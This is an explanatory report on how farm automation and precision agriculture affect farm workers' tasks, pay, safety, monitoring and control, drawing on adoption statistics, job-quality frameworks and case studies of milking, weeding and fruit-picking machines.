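# How automation and precision farming change farm work: job quality, safety, pay and control

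## Who works on farms, what the machines do, and how job quality is measured

Farm automation transfers physical tasks and decisions from people to machines and software. *Leveraging automation and digitalization for precision agriculture* (Ceccarelli, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) defines a technology as partly automated when some of its elements work without a person, as in a tractor with built-in sensors, and fully automated when all of them do. In precision farming, the farmer uses sensors, satellite positioning and software to measure how soil, plants or animals differ within a field or herd, and treats each part according to what it needs. The two often go together because nobody has time to treat thousands of plants individually by hand.

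Machines have long been replacing farm labour. US farm output grew by nearly 187% between 1948 and 2017 while the number of farm workers fell by nearly 76%, according to *Future of Work in Agriculture* (Howard and Lincoln, 2022), an editorial from the US government's institute for occupational safety. Tractors and combine harvesters took over the heavy work in those decades, but a person still steered them and decided what to do. Newer machines automate some of the steering and decisions, and some software records what each worker produces. People disagree about whether this improves the remaining jobs, partly because they consider those in very different positions, such as a dairy farmer who buys a milking robot and a picker who walks behind a conveyor that someone else bought.

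### The people on the farm

About one person in eight worldwide works in agriculture, according to *Policy for decent work in agriculture*, a review of labour policy by Meemken, Aremu and colleagues (2024). The share ranges from 48% in Africa to 5.4% in Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counted 8.4 million people working in the sector, including hunting, in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU farm workforce shrinks as agriculture share falls sharply* (2026).

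A farm operator, or farmer, runs a farm and decides what happens on it, and is usually its owner or tenant. Most farms in rich countries are family businesses. In the United States, small family farms make up 86.4% of all farms and non-family farms 2.8%, according to 2025 figures summarised by Illinois Extension (2026), a university advisory service. Operators and their relatives often do much of the work themselves, and their pay is whatever the farm has left at the end of the year. Many also have another job. About 85% of US farm households earned most of their income off the farm in 2023, according to *America’s Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (2024), from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Economic Research Service. A machine that saves labour may give these families more time to sleep, while on a large dairy with hired workers it reduces the wage bill.

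Hired workers earn a wage on a farm, and they fall into several groups. Permanent employees work all year round, milking, driving, doing repairs and managing herds. They know the farm's equipment, and owners who buy new machines usually retrain some of them. Their numbers have grown in Spain. Between 2020 and 2023, regular hiring rose by 22.2% for women and 2.3% for men, while total farm work fell by 4.0%, according to *Farm Structure Survey (FSS). Modules* (2025) from INE, Spain's statistics office.

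Seasonal workers come for weeks or months to plant, prune, pick and pack. Many are migrants, because local people with other options tend to avoid these jobs. Meemken and colleagues list the problems that researchers keep finding among seasonal workers: unpaid overtime, delayed wages, bad housing, exposure to heat and pesticides, and harassment. They add that most of the evidence is qualitative and that nobody has representative figures on how common these abuses are. Without measurements of job quality from before a machine was introduced, it is hard to tell whether the machine improved the job.

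A labour contractor recruits, supervises and pays a crew to work on a farm, and often drives the workers to the field. The farm pays the contractor, so a farmer who buys a harvesting platform may have no direct say over the wages of the people working on it. Machinery contractors, a separate trade, bring their own combine or sprayer and a skilled driver. They can be the first in a district to own expensive equipment because they spread its cost over many farms.

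Meemken and colleagues say few farm workers belong to unions partly because the many kinds of worker have different interests. Individual bargaining therefore matters more, and a worker's bargaining power depends largely on what happens if they quit. A local tractor driver who dislikes a new monitoring system can look for work at another farm, but a guest worker whose visa covers a single employer usually cannot. Guest workers who quit may lose the right to stay in the country, along with any housing the employer provides, and those who borrowed to pay for the journey still owe the money. The employer also decides whom to invite back next season, so refusing a faster pace or reporting an injury is risky.

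Labour shortages normally help workers because farms bid against each other for pickers. Tying guest workers to one employer blocks much of that competition. Some guest-worker programmes set their own minimum wage, which protects pay but does not make workers free to change employers.

### What the machines do to a job

Farm machines can replace a task, assist the person doing it, give advice, or measure the worker. For the people who work with the machines, these categories are more useful than sorting by crop or hardware, as manufacturers do.

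The milking robot, also called an automatic milking system, is the most established machine that replaces a task. A cow, drawn by feed, walks into a box-like stall when she chooses. An electronic tag identifies her, and the software checks whether enough time has passed since her last milking. If it has, the machine locates her teats. Brushes or cleaning cups then wash and disinfect the teats, and the system attaches the milking cups, milks her, applies a disinfectant and opens the gate, according to the survey article *Labor Constraints and Automation Trends in California and Wisconsin Dairy Farming*. Most of these decisions follow fixed rules. Some models use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, to find the teats in camera images or to spot signs of illness in the milk data.

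Robotic weeders depend much more on machine learning. A camera photographs the row, a neural network trained on labelled pictures separates crop from weed, and the machine hoes, sprays or burns the weed within a fraction of a second. Driverless tractors use satellite positioning to follow a route, and cameras and other sensors to detect obstacles. Howard and Lincoln describe fully driverless tractors as using artificial intelligence to perceive their surroundings. With these machines, the operator's work shifts to setting up the job, watching a screen and going out when something stops.

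Self-steering is an example of assistance. A satellite receiver finds the tractor's position, a computer compares it with the planned line, and a motor turns the wheel to correct the difference. This relies on geometry and control engineering and doesn't need machine learning. The driver stays in the cab and watches the implement behind. Variable-rate equipment also assists the driver, by changing the dose of seed, fertiliser or pesticide as the tractor crosses the field, following a map or a live sensor. Camera-guided sprayers add image recognition so that nozzles open only over weeds, but many still have a driver.

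Harvest aids are machines that help people pick crops but don't do the picking. The simplest is a slow platform or conveyor that spares workers from climbing ladders or carrying full trays. The only thing to decide is its speed, which a person usually sets. Carrying robots use positioning and obstacle sensors to shuttle trays between the pickers and the end of the row, and some also predict when the next tray will be full.

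Other tools only advise, and a person still has to act on the advice or can ignore it. A yield monitor in a combine harvester measures the flow of grain and records where each reading was taken, which gives the farmer a map of good and poor patches. Collars on cows record movement and temperature, and software flags an animal that may be sick or ready to breed. Farm management software combines such records with accounts and weather forecasts. Simple versions of these tools apply thresholds, while newer ones use machine learning to forecast yields or recognise disease in photographs. AI assistants built on language models answer questions in ordinary language. OECD's *AI in agriculture* recommends intuitive interfaces and local-language options, especially for older or less technical farmers, which suggests that ease of use is still a problem.

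Output tracking measures how fast each person works. A picker scans a badge when handing in a tray, or a scale records the tray's weight under the picker's name, and simple software works out trays per hour. The employer decides whether to use the figures to pay a piece rate (pay per unit picked), reorganise the crew or dismiss the slowest workers.

A single machine can do several of these things. The computer in a self-steering tractor also logs when the driver stops and for how long, and a platform that reduces strain on a picker's back may also set the picker's pace. The name of a technology is therefore a poor guide to the job that comes with it.

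### How common the machines are

In the most recent broad US figures, 22% of farms used some precision practice in 2025, down from 27% in 2023, according to USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025). The share was 50% in North Dakota, 42% in Iowa and 4% in West Virginia. Part of the decline may come from which farms answered, since farmers seldom remove working equipment and some of the swings between the two surveys are hard to believe (New Jersey went from 27% to 9%). The question is also very broad, covering satellite guidance, drones, electronic animal tags and milking robots in a single yes or no.

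The newest EU figures, published in July 2026, are for 2023. About 18% of farms with farmland used a precision technology or practice, and those farms managed about 44% of the land, according to the Eurostat data in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among weakest EU states for farm digitalisation* (2026). Farms counted even if soil analysis was the only such practice they used. These farms managed more than 75% of the farmland in each of Luxembourg, Finland and Estonia, and between 10% and 15% in Greece and Romania.

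Figures for single technologies are more informative. The US figures come from the USDA Economic Research Service. Ireland's come from its Central Statistics Office (CSO), which counted farms directly, and Finland's from Natural Resources Institute Finland's *Machinery and equipment of agricultural and horticultural enterprises in 2023* (2025). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 1,444 farmers in nine EU countries in 2024 for *The state of digitalisation in EU agriculture* (2025).

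| Technology | Place and year | Farms using it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-steering | US, 2023 | 9% of small, 52% of midsize and 70% of large crop farms | USDA Economic Research Service |
| Variable-rate equipment | US, 2023 | 5% of small, 32% of midsize and 45% of large crop farms | USDA Economic Research Service |
| Satellite-guided spraying | Finland, 2023 | About 12% of farms | Natural Resources Institute Finland |
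| Satellite-guided spraying | Ireland, 2023 | 9,734 farms, about 7% | CSO |
| Milking robots | US, 2023 | 19% of large farms that produce milk | USDA Economic Research Service |
| Milking robots | Ireland, 2023 | 1,150 farms, just under 1% of all farms | CSO |
| Milking robots | Nine EU countries, 2024 | 14% of livestock farmers surveyed | Joint Research Centre |
| Drones | US, 2023 | 12% of large family crop farms | USDA Economic Research Service |
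| Farm management software | EU, 2023 | About 11% of farms; France about 60% | Cyprus Mail |

The Irish share for milking robots is low because most Irish farms keep no dairy cows, so it does not contradict the higher figures in the table. Robots are more widely used in barns than in fields. The EU CAP Network (2025), a forum for the EU's farm policy, describes automated milking as widely adopted and crop farming as slower to take up robots. According to a January 2026 report by the USDA Economic Research Service, the use of precision dairy technology on US farms rose steadily between 2000 and 2021.

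Official figures put the use of "robotics" at about 7% of farms across the EU, 15.4% in Spain and slightly over 3% in Finland. The Finnish category includes high-precision satellite positioning, driverless machines and robotic picking, so a farm can count as using robotics without owning a robot. The high Spanish figure probably reflects a similarly broad category.

Robots that pick fresh fruit are far rarer than self-steering tractors or milking robots. No official data series covers them separately. The USDA adoption chart covers six groups of technology but doesn't list them, and in Finland they can only be a fraction of that 3%. Ceccarelli and colleagues found harvesting robots mostly on large farms in rich countries. Much of the difference is due to picking being harder to automate. A tractor follows a line and a cow stands in a stall of known size, but a ripe strawberry hangs behind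 leaves among unripe ones and bruises easily. Most fruit pickers are therefore more likely to encounter a harvest aid or a tracking system than a robot that replaces them.

Official statistics cannot show how much more likely this is. The Joint Research Centre's list of 32 digital tools does not include software that tracks workers. The share of farms using a tool is also a poor guide to the share of workers it affects, since a grain farm run by one person counts the same as a vegetable grower with 300 pickers.

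### What makes a farm job good or bad

Farmers often give work-related reasons for buying equipment. The USDA Economic Research Service found that among US farms with self-steering, 64% named less fatigue and half named saved labour time. Among US farms with milking robots, 77% named saved labour time. Fatigue and hours are both part of job quality, which means how good a job is for the person who does it.

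The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, divides job quality into three parts. Earnings quality combines the level of pay with how unequally it is distributed. Labour market security covers the risk of losing a job and the income support available to people who lose one. The quality of the working environment is the balance between a job's demands, such as time pressure and physical risk, and its resources, such as training and the freedom to organise one's tasks.

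Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, divides job quality more finely, into seven dimensions: physical environment, work intensity, working time, social environment, skills and discretion, prospects, and earnings. It surveys workers about each one. Keeping the dimensions separate helps in studying machines, because a machine can improve one and worsen another. A picking platform may improve the physical environment by removing the ladder but raise work intensity by speeding up the picking, and an average of the two would hide both changes. The weakness is that surveys that reach people through their home address or phone number easily miss a migrant who spends eight weeks in a farm dormitory.

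In 1979 Robert Karasek proposed the demand-control model to explain why the same workload wears out one person and suits another, which neither list does. It describes a job by its demands, meaning how fast and how hard a person must work, and its decision latitude, meaning how much say the person has over the work and how much chance to use skills. A job with heavy demands is "active" if it has wide latitude, which lets people learn, and "high-strain" if it has little. In Swedish and American survey data, Karasek found the most exhaustion and depression among people in high-strain jobs.

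The model claims that people in high-strain jobs fare worst, and that heavy demands do less harm to people who can decide how to meet them. Margot van der Doef and Stan Maes reviewed twenty years of studies in 1999 and found considerable support for the first claim but less consistent support for the second. A farmer who is her own boss may therefore still be harmed by frequent night-time alarms. The model is still useful for assessing whether a new machine changes the pace of work and whether the person working with it can reverse that change.

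### Three kinds of control

People use the word "control" to mean at least three things when they argue about farm technology. In the demand-control model, it means a worker's say over the order, method and pace of their work, also called autonomy. A picker has some of this control when she can choose her row and take a break when her back hurts.

Control can also mean an employer's power to set targets, check whether workers meet them, and reward or punish them. Electronic monitoring, in which a device or software records a worker's time, location or output, can increase that power but does not necessarily reduce the worker's autonomy by the same amount. An employer who knows exactly how many trays each person picked might stop supervising how they pick them, or might start dictating every movement.

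When farmers talk about control, they usually mean control over the machines they buy and the data those machines collect. This includes whether they can repair a tractor without the dealer and who may see their yield maps. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, the main reasons farmers gave for not sharing data were worries about privacy, security and control over it.

The same purchase can give a farmer more control in one way and less in another. A milking robot may free her from the five o'clock milking but make her dependent on a technician two hours away. If she buys software to track her pickers, she gains more control over them, but the software company may keep the records of their work on its own servers under terms she had no part in writing.

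## Four views of what automation does to farm work

Most arguments about whether a machine has helped a farm crew draw on one of four views. Robot makers and many growers say machines relieve workers of hard and dangerous tasks. Many agricultural economists expect upgrading, with higher output, more skill and better pay. Critics, many of them sociologists and trade unionists, see employers gaining control over hired workers and a growing division between a few technicians and everyone else. Other researchers distrust general predictions and look at how each machine rearranges the tasks around it.

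### Relief

Charlie Andersen founded and runs Burro, an American maker of carrying robots. Andersen (2026), in *Stop asking if robots will take farm jobs*, argues that before asking whether a robot will take a job, people should ask why anyone still has to do it. He describes eight-hour days in the heat on a tractor going up and down the same rows, and farmers whose bodies wear out long before they want to stop. In his view, workers who hand such tasks to a robot lose nothing valuable and gain time and years of health. He advises growers to start by automating the most repetitive and tiring task, often hauling bins, and to leave robotic harvesting for later.

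Germany's agriculture ministry makes a similar case, promoting digital farming partly because machines can take over heavy and monotonous work and so attract young people, according to Prause (2021), in *Digital Agriculture and Labor*. CBS News' *Automation in agriculture offers solutions for farmers* (2024) lists protection from extreme heat and easing the labour shortage among the possible benefits. A dairy farmer in Ontario, Canada, told Rotz, Gravely and colleagues (2019), for *Automated pastures and the digital divide*, that milking robots had freed the family from attaching cups for three hours at a stretch and from milking at set times.

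Robot makers have a commercial interest in this argument. In *Autonomous, Collaborate Robots*, Burro tells growers that its machines let a farm do more with the crew it has rather than replace people, and it names rising wages as one of the pressures on growers. Andersen was blunter in *Automation Represents A 'Big Shift' For Agriculture*, telling Hammerich that value was shifting from labour to capital and that "capital can own labor in the form of robots". Many critics of automation would agree with that description. It doesn't refute the case for relief, because a robot that carries full bins spares workers from carrying them, whoever profits from it.

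The relief argument is weaker on what happens to the time saved. A self-employed farmer who no longer has to milk at five can sleep later, but a hired worker who no longer hauls bins still has a shift to fill, and the employer decides how. If she spends the extra time picking, she lifts less but stoops more. If the employer sends her home early, she loses pay. The argument is therefore most convincing for people who own the machine and for hired workers who keep their hours and get lighter tasks.

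### Upgrading

Economists who expect upgrading usually start from a labour shortage. As people find better work elsewhere, farms must pay more to attract those who remain, and eventually a machine becomes cheaper than another crew. A farm that buys one can maintain or expand production with the workers it has. Each worker then produces more, so the farm can pay more, and a larger harvest creates work for others, such as packers and repair technicians. Hill, Charlton and Taylor (2025) similarly argue in *Workforce Implications From Farm Automation* that automation can raise both employment and wages by increasing farm output and creating better jobs in related businesses.

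They add that the outcome depends on why farms adopt the machines. If farms automate because workers have already left, the machine is likely to be a complement, making each remaining worker more valuable to the farm. If farms automate because the machine has become cheap while many people still depend on farm wages, it is more likely to be a substitute, reducing the need for workers. The same robot could therefore raise wages in one region and cut jobs in another.

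International bodies have taken up the optimistic version. *The State of Food and Agriculture 2022*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), forecasts a smaller but more skilled farm workforce and says digital technology is likely to raise farm wages. It calls the fear that picking robots will displace millions of workers without other prospects "not well founded". Fruit growing shows why the labour shortage matters so much to this argument. *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting*, in the agricultural economics magazine *Choices*, describes robotic harvesting of tree fruit as not yet commercial, but likely to become affordable if labour costs keep rising or seasonal workers become too hard to count on.

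Another Ontario dairy farmer interviewed for the study by Rotz and colleagues described a good example of upgrading. Before she bought robots, nine part-time workers milked 330 cows in shifts of three to four hours, and many soon left. Afterwards she had five full-time workers and one part-timer for 500 cows. She said she had bought the robots mainly to keep staff, and that she could now offer varied work, training and responsibility for part of the farm. These sound like better jobs, but there were fewer of them, and they did not necessarily go to the former part-time milkers.

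Growers who are short of workers don't always automate, because they can also recruit from further away. Prause describes how German farms that once relied on Polish seasonal workers turned to Romania, Ukraine and Georgia as Poland grew richer. Each new source of workers reduces the pressure to raise wages or automate. The better jobs may also go to people other than the current farm workers. Rotz and colleagues cite a study by the Ontario Agricultural College that counted four jobs for every graduate entering the province's food and farming sector, but a migrant picker on a seasonal permit can't easily take one of those jobs.

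### Control and division

Critics of automation often draw on labour process theory, a body of Marxist-inspired research on how employers get work out of the people they hire. It starts from a gap in the employment contract. An employer who hires a picker for ten hours buys her time and her ability to work, which Marx called labour power, but how many trays she picks depends on her effort. The employer therefore has a reason to control how she works, and technology is one way to do that.

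Harry Braverman, an American steelworker turned editor, revived this line of thought in 1974 in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. He took his main example from Frederick Taylor, the engineer who developed "scientific management". At a steel company in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, Taylor wanted each man to load 47 tons of iron a day, up from 12½. He picked a strong worker and had a supervisor with a watch tell him when to lift, walk and rest. The man reached the target, moving almost four times as much iron, and his pay rose by about 60%, from $1.15 to $1.85 a day. By Taylor's own account, only about one in eight of the gang could physically keep up.

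Braverman drew three principles from such cases. Managers first collect what workers know about their jobs and turn it into rules, so that the work no longer depends on the workers' skill. They then do the planning themselves and leave workers to carry out instructions, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Finally, they use their monopoly on this knowledge to control each step of the work. Braverman expected this to reduce workers' skill and weaken their bargaining position. He also argued that bonuses like the one at Bethlehem don't last, because employers cut them once the faster pace becomes normal.

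Braverman called farming the most widespread of all crafts, one that people learn from childhood. His argument is easy to apply to precision farming. A tractor driver who knows which parts of a field are wet may adjust the dose there by eye. Once software stores that knowledge as a map, someone in an office can set the dose, and the driver only has to sit in the cab. But when the driver is also the owner, the same person still does both the planning and the driving, so the theory fits hired workers better than family farmers.

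In 1979 the economist Richard Edwards distinguished three kinds of control over workers, a distinction that suits harvest aids. Under simple control, a boss gives orders in person, as when a foreman shouts at pickers to hurry. Under bureaucratic control, written rules, job grades and promotion keep people in line. Under technical control, the employer builds the pace into the machinery and the layout of the work, as on an assembly line, so a foreman can speed up the pickers by turning up a conveyor. With digital records, the same machine can set the pace and log who falls behind, which combines the conveyor with Taylor's watch. Critics call this combination digital Taylorism.

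Labour process researchers disagree about how much of this is inevitable. *Braverman and Class Composition* (Woodcock, Briley and colleagues, 2026) discusses the common criticism that Braverman paid too little attention to how workers resist, and cites an argument that workers often care more about pay and the intensity of the work than about control. Prause writes that workers can organise, slow down or sabotage equipment, and that the effects of a technology depend on the balance of power in the workplace. She found no loss of skill in her 14 interviews on German farming, and farmers and permanent employees said they had gained skills. But she couldn't interview any seasonal workers, the group whose jobs employers can most easily break into simple, measured tasks.

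The argument is also that automation divides the workforce. Economists use the term job polarisation when high-skilled and low-skilled jobs grow while middle-skilled jobs decline. The usual explanation is that machines are good at routine work, and much of the routine work in offices and factories was in middle-skilled jobs. Managers and cleaners have more varied tasks, which are harder to automate.

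Marinoudi and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to the Agricultural Labor Market Shaped by Robotization*, tried to measure which of 15 farm-related occupations machines could take over. They divided each occupation into tasks, and working professionals rated how important each task was, from 1 to 5. The researchers judged how far each task was routine or varied, and manual or mental. They then scored its potential for automation: 0 if no suitable technology was in sight, 0.5 if a machine could do a significant part of it, and 1 if a technology for the task existed or was under development. An occupation's overall score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance:

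score = sum of (importance × task score) ÷ sum of importance

A hypothetical job might consist of picking (importance 5, score 0.5), hauling trays (importance 3, score 1) and training newcomers (importance 2, score 0). Its overall score would be (2.5 + 3 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.55, within the researchers' middle band of 0.33 to 0.66. In the study, occupations consisting mainly of routine manual work scored highest, and those with varied tasks scored lower.

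These scores are a poor forecast of job losses. A technology could earn a full point as an experimental proof of concept, long before farms could buy it, and the scoring left out its price. Some of the work also came from farmB Digital Agriculture, a farm-software company with an interest in farms going digital. The results don't prove polarisation either. Much of the routine manual work on farms is already among the lowest paid, so if robots took over all of it, the remaining workforce would be more skilled on average, as supporters of the upgrading view expect.

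Polarisation requires some badly paid handwork to survive while jobs in the middle disappear. Rotz and colleagues report one way this can happen. A dealer in precision equipment told them that vegetable growers now put migrant workers without driving skills on tractors, because the tractors steer themselves. Growers used to hire and keep particular people because they could steer a straight line. Now a technician can set up the guidance system and almost anyone can sit in the driver's seat. This is one dealer's observation, but it shows how self-steering can downgrade a skilled job in the middle without removing the worker.

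Rotz and colleagues extend the argument about control to farmers. They compare farm data to sharecropping, in which a farmer works someone else's land and gives up part of the crop. Farmers bear the risks of farming and pay for equipment, while data platform companies use the farmers' records to improve their own products. In their view, a farmer may gain power over hired workers but lose some to a software supplier.

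### What workers and their advocates say

In this debate, hired workers are mostly described by other people. When they or their representatives speak, they mention jobs and pace more often than skill. An advocate for immigrant farm workers told CBS News, "We don't want to be replaced by machines." Workers in the same report wondered whether machines would lead to exploitation.

*Robots on the Farm* (2024), from North Carolina State University, describes a rare Spanish-language survey of farm workers. The workers valued being able to take time off, for example to visit family at home, far more than any other benefit, and they valued overtime pay least. The researcher Gutierrez-Li explained that workers expected costly protections to lead farmers to hire fewer people and buy more machines. The workers evidently accept the economists' point that expensive labour encourages automation, but they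 expect to lose their jobs to it. This fear can make them reluctant to ask for better conditions even before any robot arrives.

Dutch trade unionists describe a different problem. In *Working like machines* (Siegmann, Ivosevic and Visser, 2021), a union representative divided Dutch farming into two worlds, one with drones and robots and the other with a vast demand for cheap labour. A union consultant said that on automated sites "one person often does four people's work". She also described blueberry machines with lamps that let crews work through the night, leaving workers with long overtime and no social life.

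The same consultant also welcomed the move of asparagus, grapes and strawberries from open fields into greenhouses, where the longer growing season gives migrant workers steadier employment. A local policy adviser said greenhouse work in her area lasted from February to November. Siegmann and colleagues doubt that a longer season is enough to make the jobs secure, because Dutch rules let agencies end contracts at any time during a first phase of up to 26 weeks, and workers who reach the later phases cost more. A grower with ten months of work can still replace the workers halfway through. Employment law may therefore affect workers' job security more than greenhouses do.

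The evidence is narrow because eight of the 12 people interviewed belonged to or worked for the union, and only two were migrant workers, both shop stewards. The interviews date from 2018, when harvesting robots in the Netherlands were still experimental. The interviews are better evidence of what union representatives object to than of how common those conditions are.

### Rearrangement

Researchers who emphasise rearrangement point out that a job usually contains many tasks, and that a machine that takes over one changes the timing and difficulty of the others. *(Some)Bodies doing the work*, an essay published by the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), compares two neighbouring hop farms. On one, workers who cut hops in the field easily outpaced those stringing them at the harvesting machine, so breaks occurred naturally, but stringing became the worst job on the farm. On the other,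 a different machine let one operator replace nearly ten workers, so the people in the field had to work much faster, with fewer breaks, to keep it supplied.

Counting the jobs lost at the second farm's machine would not show what happened to the field crew. Workers would also disagree about whether harvesting had become easier, depending on where they worked. The essay's general point is that automating the worst task on a farm tends to make another task the worst one, which complicates Andersen's advice to start with the most tiring task.

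Someone also has to adapt the machine or the farm so that the two work together. A worker at a Dutch flower auction told Siegmann and colleagues that transport robots couldn't operate there because the floor was uneven, so people still drove the carts. Another interviewee joked that a pepper-picking robot would work best on a plant without leaves. Orchard owners who want robotic harvesting have to change how they manage their trees. These adjustments take time and local knowledge, and a sales estimate of hours saved can easily leave them out.

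Some of the extra work is at a desk. For *Smart farming technologies and changes to farm work*, Nettle and Ingram (2025) interviewed 17 farmers in the UK and Australia. They found that computer set-up and data work often used up the time the machines had saved. Larger farms tended to pay advisers to do this work. On small and medium-sized farms, people more often combined the tools with what they already knew, and some employees became more engaged in their work.

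Choices' *Automation or Augmentation* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to support people than replace them when equipment breaks, animals fall sick or the weather changes suddenly, because these situations require judgement. For instance, software may spot a disease earlier, while the farmer still decides what to do about it. The article also warns that a job's exposure to AI doesn't show whether the job will disappear or improve. The same objection applies to the robotisation scores above.

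The rearrangement view is the hardest to disprove, because almost any outcome counts as a rearrangement. It is most useful when it leads to a specific prediction, for example that total working time will fall by less than the time saved on the automated task. It may become less accurate as machines get better at handling uneven ground and hidden fruit.

### Where the views fit together

All four views could be true of the same farm. Suppose a vegetable grower can't find enough pickers and buys a conveyor platform. Her crew no longer carries trays, and because each picker now harvests more, she raises the hourly wage. She also sets the belt slightly faster than most of the pickers would choose, and one worker spends every morning clearing jams.

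Apicella (2025), in *Automation in Agriculture*, found similarly mixed effects in a review of 33 studies. Automation reduced the demand for low-skilled, repetitive work and created opportunities for people with technical skills, but it also risked displacement and polarisation. Upgrading and division can occur together because average skill and pay can rise while the gap between workers widens. If a farm replaces ten pickers with two technicians, the average skill and wage on the farm go up even if the pickers never find another job.

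The views differ mainly on who benefits. People who see automation as relief assume that workers get to keep some of the time and effort it saves, while critics expect employers to fill that time with more work. Economists who expect upgrading assume that workers can leave for better offers, which a guest worker tied to one employer can't do. Ownership also matters. Prause concluded that self-employed farmers felt supported by digital tools, while hired workers were more likely to come under pressure from them.

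The table shows what each view predicts. Italics mark predictions inferred from a view's reasoning, on points its supporters seldom discuss.

| | Relief | Upgrading | Control and division | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks and skills** | Heavy and repetitive tasks disappear first | Less manual work, more technical work and training | A few technicians gain skills; other jobs become simpler | Tasks change more than job titles; set-up and repair increase |
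| **Hours and stress** | Shorter, less tiring days | *Steadier hours, as farms compete to keep staff* | Faster pace and fewer breaks for hired workers | Time saved on one task partly goes into others; more mental strain |
| **Safety** | Fewer injuries and less exposure to heat | *Safer jobs, because farms must attract workers* | More strain from speed and repetition | *Some hazards disappear and new ones arise around the machine* |
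| **Monitoring** | *A side effect of little importance* | *Useful for rewarding skill and output* | Closer measurement, used to set pace and discipline workers | *Effects vary with how each manager uses the records* |
| **Farmers' control** | Farmers gain freedom from fixed routines | *Farmers gain better information and higher output* | Farmers gain power over workers but lose some to technology companies | Farmers keep the final judgement but need more outside help |
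| **Pay and employment** | *Few people lose work they would want to keep* | Wages rise; employment can rise too if a shortage drives adoption | Owners keep most of the gains; pay gaps widen | *Small or mixed effects that differ from farm to farm* |

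## Which tasks and skills change in fields and orchards

When a machine takes over part of a job in a field or orchard, people do the rest and compensate for the machine's shortcomings. Data & Society's *AI in Context* (2019) calls this extra work the "labor of integration". The amount of this work and the skill it requires vary by crop.

### Correcting the count in an orchard

In a study published in September 2026, Visser and Hernandez found that automation changes how people do the work in tree-fruit operations without displacing them, and that it still requires human knowledge. Over three years, they studied 16 operations in California and Washington State and conducted 165 interviews. Quinton (2026) reports the findings in *The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong*, published by the researchers' university, UC Davis.

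One example is a camera system that counts the fruit on the trees. A grower can use the count to estimate the crop and decide how many pickers and bins to order. The cameras overcounted, so a manager cut their figures by 14% and came closer to the real number. To choose that correction, someone must know roughly how much fruit the trees carry. The same correction may be wrong next year, or for another variety with thicker leaves, so someone has to keep checking.

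Growers describe counting fruit by hand as tedious and often inaccurate, so few people will miss it. But the new task of correcting the cameras went to a manager, and the people who used to count may not get any of that work.

Interviews like these reveal such details well, but they cannot measure how many jobs changed. They can also easily miss people who lost their jobs before the researchers arrived. Displacement should be low so far in tree fruit, because people still pick it by hand. Mechanization is more advanced in vegetable fields.

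### A weeding crew after the machine arrives

Weeding machines already work on commercial farms. *Our next move in automation*, by the fruit and vegetable growers' association Western Growers, describes harvest robots as promising but not yet spreading widely. It says much of the investment now goes to other farm machines because those work.

Without a machine, a crew walks the rows with hoes and decides at each plant what to remove. *Smart sprayers slash farm labor and herbicide costs* (Boyd) describes how TopFlavor Farms, a family vegetable business in California's Salinas Valley and the Southwest, now weeds in two passes. First, a tractor pulls a camera-guided sprayer that targets weeds growing close to the young crop. A hand crew then makes the second pass, working faster because far fewer weeds are left. The grower said the machine makes weeding easier for the crew because it deals with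 the weeds nearest the plants. Those weeds probably also take the most care to hoe, so the crew's remaining work may need less skill as well as less effort.

The farm said it saved $500,000 in labour costs over a seven-month season, roughly the price of the machine. It still uses a crew but pays for much less of the crew's time.

Some of the new work is repair. Employees at the farm TopFlavor spent more time fixing the drive system of a self-driving mechanical weeder than the parts that weeded. The farm then chose a tractor-towed sprayer, which again required a driver. Boyd reports that many manufacturers have also switched from self-driving to towed machines after hearing from growers.

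In California Insider's *Why More Farmers Are Turning to AI Machines*, a software supplier said a driverless weeder now weeds a 50-acre block of spinach in about eight hours, a job that used to take ten people two days. The supplier said its customers had cut seasonal hand-weeding by roughly 70% and hired two technicians. If the crew worked eight-hour days and the 70% applied to this block, hand-weeding would fall from 160 hours to 48. These are a seller's figures, but field tests described in UC Davis' *Fennimore* also found that weeding robots reduced the cost of hand-weeding lettuce.

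The two technicians clean cameras, change batteries and retrain the software to recognise new crop varieties. A former weeder could probably learn the first two tasks in a few days. Retraining the software, which involves collecting and labelling suitable pictures and testing the result, takes much longer to learn. A farm could split these tasks between a field worker and a specialist, or give them all to the specialist.

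The handwork that machines leave has changed little since 2017, when the Los Angeles Times photographed a 17-year-old worker from Oaxaca, Mexico, hoeing lettuce near Salinas. A computer-guided machine had done most of the thinning (removing surplus seedlings), and her small crew hoed what it had missed. Hampton's *Labor expenses push farmers to automate* and Ag Alert's *New 'smart' farm tech targets vegetable production* report similar reductions in handwork for other jobs.

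| Job | By hand | With the machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning lettuce | About 20 workers | A machine and a small crew to hoe what it missed | Los Angeles Times |
| Potting young trees | 12 workers | 8 workers trained to run a robotic line | Hampton |
| Planting tomatoes | 30 contract labourers | 4 employees | Hampton |
| Harvesting lettuce | 25 workers | 1 operator, according to the maker | Ag Alert |

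These are single cases, and buyers and sellers are more likely to talk about machines that succeeded. Still, the cases show that the finding from tree fruit is not a general rule. None of the accounts include what happened to the workers who were no longer needed. They may have moved to other tasks or farms, or lost the work.

A crew leader in Napa County, California, told Hampton that growers were choosing machines more often and people were working less. Wine sales had also slumped, so machines were probably not the only reason for the lack of work at the grape harvest.

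### Picking strawberries behind a robot

*The Intractable Strawberry* (Scott, 2024), a master's thesis that Visser supervised, follows a start-up's attempt to build a strawberry-picking robot in California. Scott gives the company the pseudonym Harvest Bot. The robot uses cameras to detect the dark red of ripe fruit against leaves, soil and plastic sheeting. One of its four hands then picks the berry with suction and a claw and places it in a large tray. According to the company, each machine picked about 100 pounds an hour, roughly as much as an average worker, and would let a grower manage with 30% fewer workers.

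One operator could run eight berry-picking robots, but a crew still had to follow them and pick the berries they had missed. This crew was smaller than usual and moved about 25% faster, because less fruit was left. The workers resented the change, since they earned a piece rate and now had less to pick. In 2023, growers were discussing a higher rate. The robots became less accurate as the foliage grew denser, so a farm would have needed more pickers later in the season. That would be hard to arrange with guest workers, whose contracts set minimum and maximum hours.

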